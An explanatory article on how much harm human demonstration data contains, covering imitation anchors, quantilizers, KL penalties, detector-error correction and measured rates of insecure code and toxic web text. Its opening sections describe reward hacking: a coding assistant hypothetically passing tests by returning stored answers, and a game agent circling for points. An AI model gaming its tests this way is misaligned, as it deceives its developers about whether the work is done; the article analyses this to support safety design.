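# How much harm ordinary human demonstration data contains, and what that means for AI systems anchored to it

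## What is an imitation anchor, and what does its harm rate measure?

An imitation anchor is a distribution of human-like behaviour that designers keep an AI system close to, in the hope that a system that acts roughly as people do will rarely do anything terrible. A model learns to imitate people from demonstration data, which is a record of what they did. Examples include code in public repositories, web pages, the logs of cars with human drivers, and hospital records of which treatment a doctor chose for which patient. The simplest way to learn from this data is behavioural cloning, in which developers train a model by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's next action. For a language model, the next action is the next piece of text, so its first stage of training is in effect behavioural cloning on a large share of what people have written.

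Imitation alone makes a system about as good as the people it copies, and developers usually want more. The developers of a coding assistant, for example, want secure code that does what the user needs, but they score it automatically by whether it passes a set of tests. The test score is a proxy reward, a measurable score that the system optimises and that only approximates what its designers want. An assistant that optimises it hard enough may find programs that pass in unintended ways, for instance by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. Simpler systems have done similar things. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent learning to maximise its score in the boat-racing game Coastrunners that drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

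So the developers might let the assistant optimize the test score only while its code stays close to what programmers actually write. That human-like distribution is the anchor. The literature also calls it a "base distribution", "base policy" or "reference policy", where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Programmers seldom write code that detects its own tests, so an assistant that stays close to them should seldom do it either. But programmers do write insecure code, so the anchor contains that too. The anchor's protection therefore depends on its harm rate, which is the fraction of items or actions that count as harmful under a stated definition and unit. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where "trusted" distributions would come from and how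 anyone would estimate their expected error. For anchors built from human data, estimating that error is largely a matter of measuring the data.

### Two ways of staying close

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the anchor's actions, ranked by proxy reward. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design. With q = 10%, the coding assistant would draft many programs the way programmers would, sort them by test score and return a random one from the best tenth. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the anchor (this factor is the density ratio), so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the anchor's, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Demski and Garrabrant compare the anchor to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely fine, even if nobody can vouch for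 any particular apple. But if a twentieth of the heap is rotten, rotten apples could make up half of the top tenth. Carey points out that the demonstrations must include any behaviour that the designers require but have left out of the reward.

A KL penalty works during training by subtracting reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the anchor. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the first distribution's actions, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. The order of the distributions matters. Suppose the anchor takes some action one time in a million, the new policy takes it half the time, and the two otherwise agree. The divergence is 6.2 nats if the average runs over the new policy's actions, but only 0.7 nats if it runs over the anchor's. Developers use the first order,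 which heavily penalizes a policy for often doing what the anchor almost never does. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models of the time had been trained with such a penalty. They also note that the argument requires little trust in the anchor, which may be flawed in many ways provided it avoids the particular bad outcomes that the designers fear. If it doesn't avoid them, the penalty doesn't help, because a policy isn't penalized for causing harm at the same rate as the anchor.

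### What counts as harm, and out of how many

"Insecure code" has several workable definitions, and they give different rates. Researchers can count functions that match an entry in CWE, a public catalogue of types of software weakness, such as building a database query out of raw user input. Many matches will never matter, since no attacker can reach them. Researchers can instead count code behind an entry in CVE, a public register of specific known vulnerabilities, but this misses every flaw that nobody has reported. In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) labelled over a million commits (saved changes to a program's code) from the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg. They started with commits known to fix a vulnerability, traced each vulnerability back to the commit that introduced it, and assumed that all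 other commits were neutral, because no perfect security test exists. Labels like these count only discovered harm, so the true rate is probably higher.

The unit of counting matters at least as much. One flawed function in a project of 500 functions is a harm rate of 0.2% by function and 100% by project. The rate in driving data likewise depends on whether the unit is a second, a mile or a trip. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures content that breaks its rules. Pinterest counts views rather than posts because some posts reach far more people than others. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules and draws half of all views, the rate is 1% by post and 50% by view. The paper also mentions counting by user, as the share of daily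 users who saw at least one violating item. In demonstration data, the counterpart of a view is an item's weight in training. A flawed file that people have copied into a thousand repositories has a thousand times the weight of a file that exists once, unless the developers remove duplicates.

A plain harm rate also gives trivial and catastrophic flaws the same weight, but the quantilizer bound concerns expected cost, which depends on severity. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1% of functions contain a flaw that costs 100 euros to fix, and one in 100,000 contains a flaw that costs 10 million. The cheap flaws add 1 euro per function to the expected cost, and the expensive ones add 100. About 99% of the expected cost therefore comes from roughly a thousandth of the harmful functions. An auditor who read 10,000 functions would find about a hundred cheap flaws and, nine times out of ten,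 no expensive one. In that case, the auditor would report a roughly correct harm rate but underestimate the expected cost by a factor of about a hundred.

A harm rate also depends on which situations it averages over. The marginal harm rate is the rate over a whole dataset, and a conditional rate is the rate in one kind of situation or after one kind of prompt. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of the functions in a corpus build database queries and that 30% of those are insecure, while only 0.4% of the other functions are. The marginal rate is then about 1%. A company that builds web shops might deploy the assistant where half of the work is database queries, and there the same human habits would produce insecure code about 15% of the time. The rate is higher only because database queries make up more of the work. Dobi and colleagues plan for this by storing how many of each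 sampled item's views came from each country or part of the site, so that one sample gives the rate in any segment.

For anchored systems, the conditional rate usually matters more than the marginal rate. When an assistant is asked for a database query, the relevant anchor is what programmers write in reply to that request, and a quantilizer multiplies the harm in that distribution, not the average harm across the whole corpus. The marginal rate can be 1% even if the conditional rate is near 100% in some rare situation. If users often put the system in that situation, or its own actions tend to lead it there, the marginal rate is almost irrelevant.

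### From one action to a whole episode

A harm rate per action can look negligible until someone multiplies it out. A coding agent that edits files, runs commands and reads the results can easily take a hundred actions on one task. If each action is harmful with probability p, and the actions are independent, then all T actions in an episode are harmless with probability (1 − p)^T, and at least one is harmful with probability

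1 − (1 − p)^T.

With p = 0.1%, the chance of any harm is 9.5% over T = 100 actions and 63% over T = 1,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 actions, p would have to be about 0.01%, ten times lower.

The 9.5% from the formula assumes that harmful actions occur independently, and it is near the top of the possible range. If harmful actions never fell in the same episode, 10% of episodes would contain one. If instead one programmer in a thousand wrote every line insecurely and the others never did, the rate per action would still be 0.1%, but only 0.1% of episodes would contain any harm, and each of those would contain a hundred harmful actions. The expected number of harmful actions per episode is 0.1 in every case, so clustering changes how many episodes contain harm but not the total amount of harm.

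The assumption can also fail in a way that makes 9.5% an underestimate. Researchers often measure p on isolated actions, but in an episode, earlier actions create the situations for later ones. A bad design decision at step 5 may make an insecure shortcut at step 60 much more likely, which would raise the average rate within episodes above the rate on isolated actions.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

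Nobody can read a million functions by hand, so researchers run a detector: a rule, a classifier or a language model that labels each item harmful or harmless. Its recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. (Epidemiologists use the terms sensitivity for recall, specificity for one minus the false-positive rate, and positive predictive value for precision.)

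The flagged rate is in general not the true rate, because it adds the harmful items that the detector caught to the harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to labels from language models.

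Suppose a corpus holds a million functions, of which 2,000 (0.2%) are insecure, and the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Invented example | Functions | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Secure | 998,000 | 9,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,580 |

The detector flags 1.158% of the corpus, almost six times the true rate, and 86% of its flags are false. The correction recovers the true rate: (1.158% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.2%. Dobi and colleagues note that when one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest therefore tunes its detector mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a set minimum. Its experts also find that most false positives are borderline material that the written policy narrowly permits, so some of what the correction removes as detector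 error reflects disagreement about what counts as harm.

The correction works in the example because the false-positive rate is known exactly. If the researchers believed it was 1.2%, the formula would give an impossible harm rate of −0.05%. If they believed it was 0.9%, they would get 0.33%. A comparable mistake about recall changes the result much less. Using 60% instead of 80% moves the estimate from 0.2% to 0.27%. The false-positive rate is also hard to measure precisely. An estimate from 1,000 hand-labelled secure functions has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is larger than the harm rate itself. Reducing that error to 0.02 points would take about 250,000 labels.

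This problem occurs in real applications. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, correct the HIV prevalence estimate from a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits whether language models recommend items that exist in a catalogue. The specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

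Low recall can instead make the flagged rate much lower than the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checks the work of automated transaction agents and catches about a fifth of the known types of defect. With recall that low, a flagged rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%. This range is only illustrative, because the recall figure counts types of defect while the flagged rate counts single turns of conversation, and the formula needs both in the same unit. On one set of conversations the checker flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a true rate from a flagged rate of zero. The formula also fails as recall approaches the false-positive rate, because its denominator goes to zero. When the two rates are equal, the detector flags harmful and harmless items equally often, so its output carries no information about the true rate.

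### Why precision does not carry over from a balanced test set

Developers often test detectors on sets that are half harmful and half harmless, and report the precision. On a set of 1,000 insecure and 1,000 secure functions, the detector from the invented example would flag 800 of the insecure functions and 10 of the secure ones, for a precision of 98.8%. On the raw corpus, the same detector has the same recall and false-positive rate, but its precision is 13.8%, only because secure functions make up a much larger share of the corpus. A researcher who multiplied the flagged rate of 1.158% by 98.8% would report that 1.14% of the corpus is insecure, when the true figure is 0.2%.

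Lee and colleagues point out that a detector's probability of flagging a harmful or harmless item can stay the same across datasets, while the probability that a flagged item is harmful generally changes with how common harm is. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that they mislead when those events are overrepresented in the test set.

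Nguyen and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Earlier studies of tools that predict which commits introduce vulnerabilities had left out neutral commits, which neither introduce nor fix one. Leaving them out of the FFmpeg and Linux data gave roughly 0.9 safe commits for every vulnerable one, while including them raised the ratio to about 17 to 1 in FFmpeg and 217 to 1 in Linux. They tested eight tools with and without neutral commits and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect tool. When neutral commits were included, the eight tools' average score on Linux fell from 0.805 to 0.016. On FFmpeg, the tool that had done best without neutral commits fell from 0.96 to 0.111. They attribute the fall mainly to the imbalance between safe and vulnerable commits.

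Their setup also suggests caution about recall and the false-positive rate, which are supposed to carry over from one dataset to another. Every safe commit in the balanced sets fixed a vulnerability. Ordinary commits look different, and a detector may well flag them at a different rate. Edwards and colleagues require error rates that carry over to the main study, and they say the lack of suitable information about these rates is perhaps the largest obstacle to using the correction. Dobi and colleagues deal with this by drawing the items for human checking from the same probability sample that they use for the measurement. A purely random sample would contain very few violations, so they pick risky-looking items more often and then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. The oversampling raised the share of violating items in the sample six- to elevenfold, and the weights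 keep it from biasing the estimated rate.

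## How much human-written code is insecure?

Estimates of how much human-written code is insecure range from one file in 4,400 to one function in eleven, depending on the measure. The low figure counts files that somebody later changed to fix a publicly registered vulnerability. The high one counts C functions that match a pattern on a scanner's list. Designers of an anchored coding assistant would instead want to know the share of code that an attacker could exploit, weighted by the damage. Nobody has measured that share directly, but working out why the two figures differ so much narrows the range it could fall in.

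### What a scanner flags

The high figure comes from a comparison of human and machine code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions from about 34,000 open-source repositories on GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing code, and had language models write their own versions from the same descriptions. They ran every function through Semgrep, a static analyser, which is a program that inspects code without running it. Semgrep compares the code with a library of risky patterns, such as a call that passes a variable straight to the operating system's command line. Each of its security rules carries the number of a CWE entry. The results for the human functions were:

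| Language | Functions | Flagged at least once | Share | Most frequent weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 285,249 | 15,835 | 5.6% | Missing checks for unusual conditions (CWE-754) |
| Java | 221,795 | 6,660 | 3.0% | Sensitive information in log files (CWE-532) |
| C | 280,518 | 24,976 | 8.9% | Buffer overflow (CWE-120) |

Half of all findings in human C code are buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data. Reads past the end of a buffer and calls to functions considered dangerous bring the total to 86%. These errors dominate in C and not in Python or Java because C programmers manage memory by hand. In Java, the second most common finding is debugging code left switched on. In Python, missing checks account for 13,157 of 25,678 findings, and command injection (letting a user's input reach the command line) for 2,243.

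Semgrep also grades its findings by severity. About 58% of the Python findings are "informational", and nearly all of those are the missing checks. Only about 7% fall into the top two grades, which mark patterns that are risky whatever code surrounds them. The share is similar in Java (7.6%) and much higher in C (23%). Since one function can have several findings, at most 0.6% of the Python functions, 0.4% of the Java functions and 4.8% of the C functions contain a high-severity one. A broader definition of harm gives a much higher figure. Pylint, a general checker for Python, found some defect in 55% of the human functions. But almost half of its findings flag code that uses another class's internal members, which breaks a convention but is often deliberate.

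A flag shows that a piece of code matches a pattern, but not that an attacker can exploit it. Improta and colleagues ran Semgrep on each function without the program that calls it. Semgrep could therefore flag a function that builds a command from its argument, even if the function is harmless because every caller passes a fixed string. The absence of a flag proves even less, because the rules only cover patterns that somebody has written down. If a programmer forgets to check whether a user has permission to delete a file, there may be nothing in the text for a pattern to match.

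The researchers inspected a random selection of findings and saw no rule that misfired systematically, but they did not estimate the scanner's precision. They argue that false positives cancel out in their study because they scanned human and machine code with the same rules, so a rule that flags too much inflates both counts. That is reasonable for a comparison, but false positives don't cancel out of an absolute rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction would need Semgrep's recall and false-positive rate on this corpus, and the study measured neither. A false-positive rate of 5.6% would be enough to account for every flagged Python function.

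Interpreting a code scanner's flags is harder than scanning code at scale. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) mentions an earlier audit that ran Semgrep over more than four million Python functions from GitHub.

The sample also leans towards tidy code. The Python and Java functions come from CodeSearchNet, a collection of documented functions from popular repositories. The C functions come from a similar collection, and the researchers kept only those with fairly long descriptions. The sample therefore excludes undocumented code, which may well be worse, though this study can't show whether it is.

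### What version history reveals

The low figure comes from checking whether maintainers later fixed the code. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined The Stack v2, a public collection of source code for training language models. The full collection holds 583 million distinct file versions, and the smallest, most heavily cleaned edition holds 87 million. The version-control system Git identifies each file version by a hash computed from its content. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up these hashes in World of Code, an archive of the history of nearly all public repositories, to find every commit in any project that replaced one of these versions with a newer one. If the commit message contained a word like "fix", "bug" or "error", they treated the old version as buggy. If it contained a CVE number, they treated the old version as vulnerable.

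In the cleaned edition, 10.2% of the files had a newer version, and for 14.4% of those, the update looked like a bug fix. So about 1.5% of the files contain a bug that has apparently already been fixed. Commits that cite a CVE had replaced 19,944 of the 87,175,702 files, or 0.02%, and the commit messages named 6,947 different CVEs. The median update to a file in the collection dated from June 2020, and the collection appeared in 2024. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing the buggy files with their fixed versions.

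Cleaning seems to have helped somewhat. Multiplying the percentages that they report for a sample of the full collection gives a rate of roughly 0.07%, about three times as high. (The same multiplication gives 0.03% for the cleaned edition, close to the actual count, so the shortcut is probably not far off.)

This count includes a vulnerable file only if someone noticed the flaw, registered it, published a fix and cited the CVE number in the commit message. Vulnerable files are missed at every step. Nine tenths of the cleaned edition has no newer version, so the method can't flag those files even if they are vulnerable. More than half of the files are first versions that nobody changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that few people used them, since frequently run code rarely works perfectly at the first attempt, but they say they haven't tested this inference. If a developer pastes a vulnerable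 file into another project and renames one variable, the copy has a new hash, so a later fix to the original doesn't reveal that the copy is vulnerable.

The method also overcounts. It includes every file that a CVE-citing commit changed, even those the maintainer changed only in passing, and 3 of 20 randomly chosen "fix" commits were not clear bug fixes. But the count includes only 1.7 files per CVE-citing commit, so incidental changes probably don't inflate it by much more than a factor of two. The missing files are a far bigger problem, so it is safe to treat 0.02% as a lower limit.

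### Where the factor of hundreds comes from

Semgrep's rates are about 130 times (Java), 240 times (Python) and 390 times (C) the version-history rate of 0.02%. The real gap is wider, because Semgrep's rates are per function and the version-history rate is per file.

Severity explains part of the gap, because few people register a CVE for a missing check that has no consequences. Counting only high-severity findings lowers the factor to at most 28 in Python and 18 in Java, but it stays around 200 in C.

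Much of the rest probably comes from how little anyone has looked for vulnerabilities in most code. Nguyen and colleagues studied the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, which get far more attention from security researchers than an average repository does. About 0.5% of commits to Linux and 5.6% of commits to FFmpeg introduced a vulnerability that somebody later found and fixed. Those rates are about 20 and 240 times the rate in The Stack v2, though the comparison is rough because commits aren't files. It seems unlikely that Linux developers are careless enough, compared with other developers, to explain such a large difference.

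So 0.02% is far too low an estimate of the anchor's harm rate, and the 5.6% figure for Python consists mostly of trivial issues. A more direct approach is to attack the flagged code and see whether it can be exploited.

### One flaw, attacked at scale

Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, did this for a single weakness, path traversal. They targeted a few lines of JavaScript that turn a computer into a simple web server for the files in one folder. The program appends the path in a visitor's request to the folder's own path. In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a visitor who includes enough of them can get outside the folder and read any file that the server program can read, such as the system's list of user accounts.

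The oldest copy found dates from 2010, on GitHub's site for sharing snippets. Commenters warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018. Others replied that the code was safe, and one of them had tested it. The test was misleading because web browsers and the standard command-line tool for such requests remove the double dots from the path before sending it. An attacker can use a tool that doesn't. In 2015 the same code appeared in a community document for Mozilla developers, where it stayed until 2022. It also appeared that year on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, on a page that has since had over 758,000 views. Several programming courses also taught it. People had therefore been copying the flaw from each other for a decade before language models began to reproduce it.

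To find the descendants, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files that contain the pattern's typical keywords, and then narrowed down the results in steps:

| Step | Files |
| --- | --- |
| Matched the keywords | 41,870 |
| Flagged by Semgrep | 8,397 |
| Started automatically, so open to attack | 4,489 |
| Successfully attacked | 1,756 |

An attack counted as successful if it retrieved a marker file from outside the served folder, so these 1,756 cases are confirmed. Their median severity was 9.1 on the standard ten-point scale.

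Of the flagged files that started automatically, 39% were exploitable. This is probably the best available estimate of how often a flag marks a exploitable flaw, but it covers only one well-understood weakness and a rule that traces a visitor's input through the program. I would not expect Semgrep's vaguer rules to be right as often, and the missing checks in Python are an example. Even for this flaw, 39% may be too low, because the attacks came from a fixed list and a more skilled attacker might find others that work. Of the flagged files that did not start automatically, the researchers got the 30 most popular running by hand, and 9 of those were exploitable.

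They know less about what Semgrep missed. They checked about 30 popular files that it had passed as safe and found no vulnerable ones. But a sample of 30 could contain no vulnerable files even if almost 10% of the files Semgrep passed were vulnerable. At that rate, more than 3,000 of the 33,436 passed files would be vulnerable, more than the attacks confirmed.

Few of these flaws will disappear soon. Of the 464 projects that received the full details and a patch, 63 fixed the problem. The unfixed code will presumably be in the next training corpus too. Removing exact duplicates won't filter out much of it, because developers adapted the code as they copied it.

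The researchers also asked eight chatbots (counting the modes of Microsoft's Copilot separately) to write such a file server, ten times each. Of the 80 servers, 76 were vulnerable. When the researchers then asked for a secure version in the same conversation, 42 of 80 were still vulnerable, and when they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 were. They can't tell whether the chatbots learned the pattern mainly from the GitHub projects or from the tutorials and forum answers. Either way, a flaw found in only a tiny fraction of all code can be the normal response to one particular request.

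Forum pages are also flawed as demonstration data because the discussion often ignores the vulnerability. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, collected 300 Stack Overflow questions with vulnerable code. In one example, a programmer asks why stray characters appear at the end of each web address in a file. The script also switches off the check on a website's identity, which lets an attacker intercept the traffic. A good answer to the question removes the stray characters but leaves the vulnerability in place. By design, other users had pointed out the security problem in exactly half of the 300 cases, so the collection can't show how often such problems go unmentioned.

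### The rate where security is at stake

Most code does nothing that could create a security flaw. A function that computes an average or sets the colour of a button can be badly written without helping an attacker, and such functions lower the rate of insecurity across all code. The path-traversal study leaves most of them out, because its keywords select programs that read files and answer requests over the web. At least 4.2% of the files it selected (1,756 of 41,870) are exploitable through this one flaw. Semgrep reported path traversal 14 times in the 221,795 human-written Java functions of Improta and colleagues, or about 0.006%. The languages and units differ, and the first figure counts successful attacks while the second counts flags. But the first rate is more than 600 times the second, and most of that gap is probably because ordinary functions rarely handle file requests from untrusted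 users.

Improta and colleagues also provide a comparison within one dataset. They built a benchmark from tasks on which at least two of their three language models had each produced three or more findings, with at least one type of problem in common. They did not select on whether the human version had any findings. In a sample of 200 tasks per language, Semgrep flagged these shares of the human versions:

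| Language | All human functions | Human functions on issue-prone tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| Java | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| C | 8.9% | 40.0% |

The rate is about three to four and a half times as high on the selected tasks. High-severity findings also rise, to 15% of the C functions from at most 4.8% overall. Only about half of the tasks were selected even partly for a security weakness, and the rest were selected for ordinary defects such as unused parameters, so selecting on security alone might show a larger increase. The selection also dropped trivial functions, which would raise the rate somewhat even if the remaining tasks were no riskier than average. Still, the human rate is higher on tasks that researchers picked for AI mistakes, which suggests that some requests tend to result in insecure code whether a human or an AI answers them. For an assistant that constantly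 gets such requests, 40% is a more relevant starting point than 8.9%, though the same doubts about what a flag means apply.

### How much of the newer code did people write?

The human-written Python and Java functions come from a 2019 collection, made before AI coding assistants were in general use, so they are a fairly clean sample of human habits. A corpus from 2026 would be less clean because it could include code written with those assistants.

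In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions from human-written ones. To be sure the human examples were written by humans, they used mainly code from 2018. To make the AI examples, they had one language model describe a human-written function and another write a function from that description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. They used it to estimate that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that contributors in the United States put on GitHub at the end of 2024, and 11.7% of those from contributors in China.

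A second estimate is weak because its detector often mislabels human-written code as AI-written. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, labelled between 25% (Java) and 45% (TypeScript) of the files in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories as AI-written. On a balanced test set, their detector had a precision and a recall of about 72% each, which implies that it would label about 29% of files as AI-written in a corpus that contained no AI code. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which adjusts for these errors, gives 38% for TypeScript and −7% for Java. The TypeScript files therefore probably contain a good deal of AI code, but the Java result is uninformative.

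Another approach is to look for the signatures that some coding agents leave on their work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts 7.8 million GitHub commits over 13 months that name Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. But signatures come in several forms, and researchers who look for only one miss most of the code. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found 850,157 commits by the agent Claude Code in one snapshot of World of Code. The usual method, searching for the agent's own account, would have found 3.3% of them. Other tools, such as the code editor Cursor, left no trace in the commits, only a configuration file in the project.

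Researchers who need human code from recent years therefore tend to get a mixture of human and AI-assisted code. *Agent or Human?* (2026) labels a commit as human if it carries no known AI signature and doesn't look like a bot's work, but warns that this doesn't rule out AI assistance. An anchor trained on such commits partly imitates earlier models. Its harm rate may differ from the human rate, because the models Improta and colleagues tested made different mistakes from people. The models' code had more flagged functions in Python and Java but fewer severe findings in C.

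One way to avoid the mixture is to use old code, as Wang and colleagues did when they took their trusted human examples from 2008 to 2010. Code that old is fine for training a detector, but an assistant anchored to it would not learn the libraries and security practices that programmers have adopted since.

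## How much human text is toxic or otherwise harmful?

The most detailed count so far found that about 2% to 4% of English web pages are toxic, but other detectors have given rates from 0.01% to 16% for similar collections. As with code, much of the spread comes from differences in definitions and detectors. Text poses an added difficulty because people often write about harmful things without doing any harm. For example, a page that helps people through suicidal thoughts shares much of its vocabulary with a page that encourages suicide.

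### Promoting a harm and discussing it

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into three categories. A page is "topical" if it discusses a harmful subject neutrally, like a BBC article on why some people believe the Earth is flat. It is "toxic" if it promotes the harm or helps people do it, like a guide to buying drugs on the dark web. Any other page is labeled safe.

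They took a million pages from each of three collections. Common Crawl is a public archive that adds terabytes of web text every month. C4 is a cleaned version of it, whose makers removed pages containing words from a blocklist, and FineWeb is a newer cleaned version. OpenAI's model GPT-4 Omni then labelled all three million pages, following detailed written instructions. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the share of toxic pages and the second the share of topical ones:

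| Subject | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.3% / 2.8% | 0.3% / 3.5% |
| Ideology (disinformation, radicalisation, bias) | 0.2% / 0.7% | 0.5% / 1.6% | 0.6% / 2.1% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.9% / 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% / 0.6% | 0.7% / 1.2% | 0.9% / 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 0.7% | 1.6% / 1.3% |
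| All subjects | 4.1% / 3.4% | 2.1% / 6.8% | 3.9% / 10.6% |

(A page can count under several subjects, so the toxic rates add up to slightly more than their total.)

Sexual content, mostly pornography, accounts for about half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl. The cleaned collections have much less of it, but they are hardly cleaner, if at all, on the other four subjects, where the toxic rates add up to 2.1% in Common Crawl, 1.9% in C4 and 3.4% in FineWeb. Toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, mostly about extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, are almost twice as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl. One likely reason is that quality filters remove many shopping pages, which increases the share of everything that remains. Mendu and colleagues give this explanation for the higher topical rates, and it should apply to toxic pages too.

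A detector that flagged every page on a harmful subject would flag up to 14.5% of FineWeb and 7.5% of Common Crawl. FineWeb would then look about twice as harmful as the raw web, although its toxic rate is slightly lower.

The same table gives a rough rate of toxicity for each subject. Of the pages that deal with illegal activities, more than half are toxic in Common Crawl (0.8 out of 1.4) and about a quarter in FineWeb. For hate and violence, the share is only about 14% in Common Crawl and 8% in FineWeb. For self-inflicted harm, it is 69% and 55%. If a model imitated FineWeb perfectly, about one in 25 of all its pages would therefore be toxic, but about half of its pages on self-inflicted harm would be.

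### How far to trust the labels

To test the detector, two experts labelled 491 web pages by hand. Against their labels, GPT-4 Omni had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages. It did best on sexual content, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87. Precision and recall were only 0.73 and 0.61 on hate and violence, and 0.80 and 0.57 on ideology, so the model missed about two fifths of the toxic pages in those two categories. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak result on hate to news reports that repeat a hateful statement without endorsing it.

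Precision on self-inflicted harm was 0.59, but the test set had only 12 toxic pages on that subject. The figures are consistent with 10 of those pages caught and 7 false alarms. So the 55% rate for FineWeb could easily be much too high, and the test set is too small to show by how much.

The overall recall of 0.79 may be too high. To find enough harmful pages for the experts to label, the researchers first used a broad prompt to select about 50,000 candidates from a million Common Crawl pages. Toxic pages that this prompt missed had little chance of getting into the test set. The broad prompt had caught every harmful page in a trial on about 200 pages, but it may have missed some in the larger sample, because it selected only 5% of those pages, while the final prompt labelled as much as 7.5% of Common Crawl toxic or topical.

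False alarms are harder to assess because precision measured on a test set with many toxic pages can overstate precision on a corpus with few. Up to 167 of the 491 test pages are toxic, so the reported precision and recall imply about 20 false alarms among roughly 324 harmless pages, a false-positive rate of 6%. If the detector made mistakes that often across Common Crawl, false alarms alone would exceed the 4.1% it flagged.

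The detector's false-alarm rate on the test set almost certainly doesn't hold for the web, because about two thirds of the harmless test pages discuss a harmful subject, and few web pages do. If the detector wrongly flags about 9% of harmless pages on harmful subjects and no other harmless pages, that would account for all 20 false alarms. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives true rates of about 4.8% for Common Crawl, 1.9% for C4 and 3.7% for FineWeb, all close to the published ones. But if the detector also wrongly flags 1% of pages on other subjects, the rates fall to 3.6%, 0.7% and 2.6%. The test set has only about 110 such pages, too few to rule that out. So the Common Crawl figure is fairly reliable, while the C4 figure could be too high by a factor of three.

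Mendu and colleagues tuned their prompt for GPT-4 Omni, and it doesn't work equally well with every model. On the same test set, recall was 0.55 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and only 0.23 with the smaller Gemma 2. An auditor who used their definition and prompt with a cheaper model could therefore report a much lower rate for the same pages.

### The same text, measured differently

The two estimates that differ most come from the same study and describe the same collection. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten large collections for toxic language, using both a word list and a classifier. In C4, the word list found toxic language in 0.01% of documents, and the classifier found it in 5.75%.

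The 0.01% figure is weak evidence of how much toxic text C4 contains, because its makers had already cleaned it with a word list. The audit used a different list, but the two overlap so much that one large group of offensive terms on the audit's list appeared only 47 times in 365 million documents. Collections without such a filter contain millions of these terms. Both the filter and the audit miss insults that contain no listed word.

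The 5.75% is high partly because the researchers counted a whole document as toxic if their classifier flagged a single sentence. The classifier was trained on text from Wikipedia and Twitter and scored each sentence separately. A small rate per sentence therefore adds up over a document, just as a small harm rate per action adds up over an episode. The median C4 document has 227 words and punctuation marks, which is perhaps 11 sentences. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in 190, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5.75% of such documents even if none of them were toxic. A newspaper article that quotes one insult also counts as toxic under this rule.

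Any rule of this kind makes long documents look worse. By the word list, 16.6% of the academic papers in one collection contain toxic language, compared with 13.8% of the documents in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users linked to. But the papers are much longer, and they contain less than a third as many offensive terms per word.

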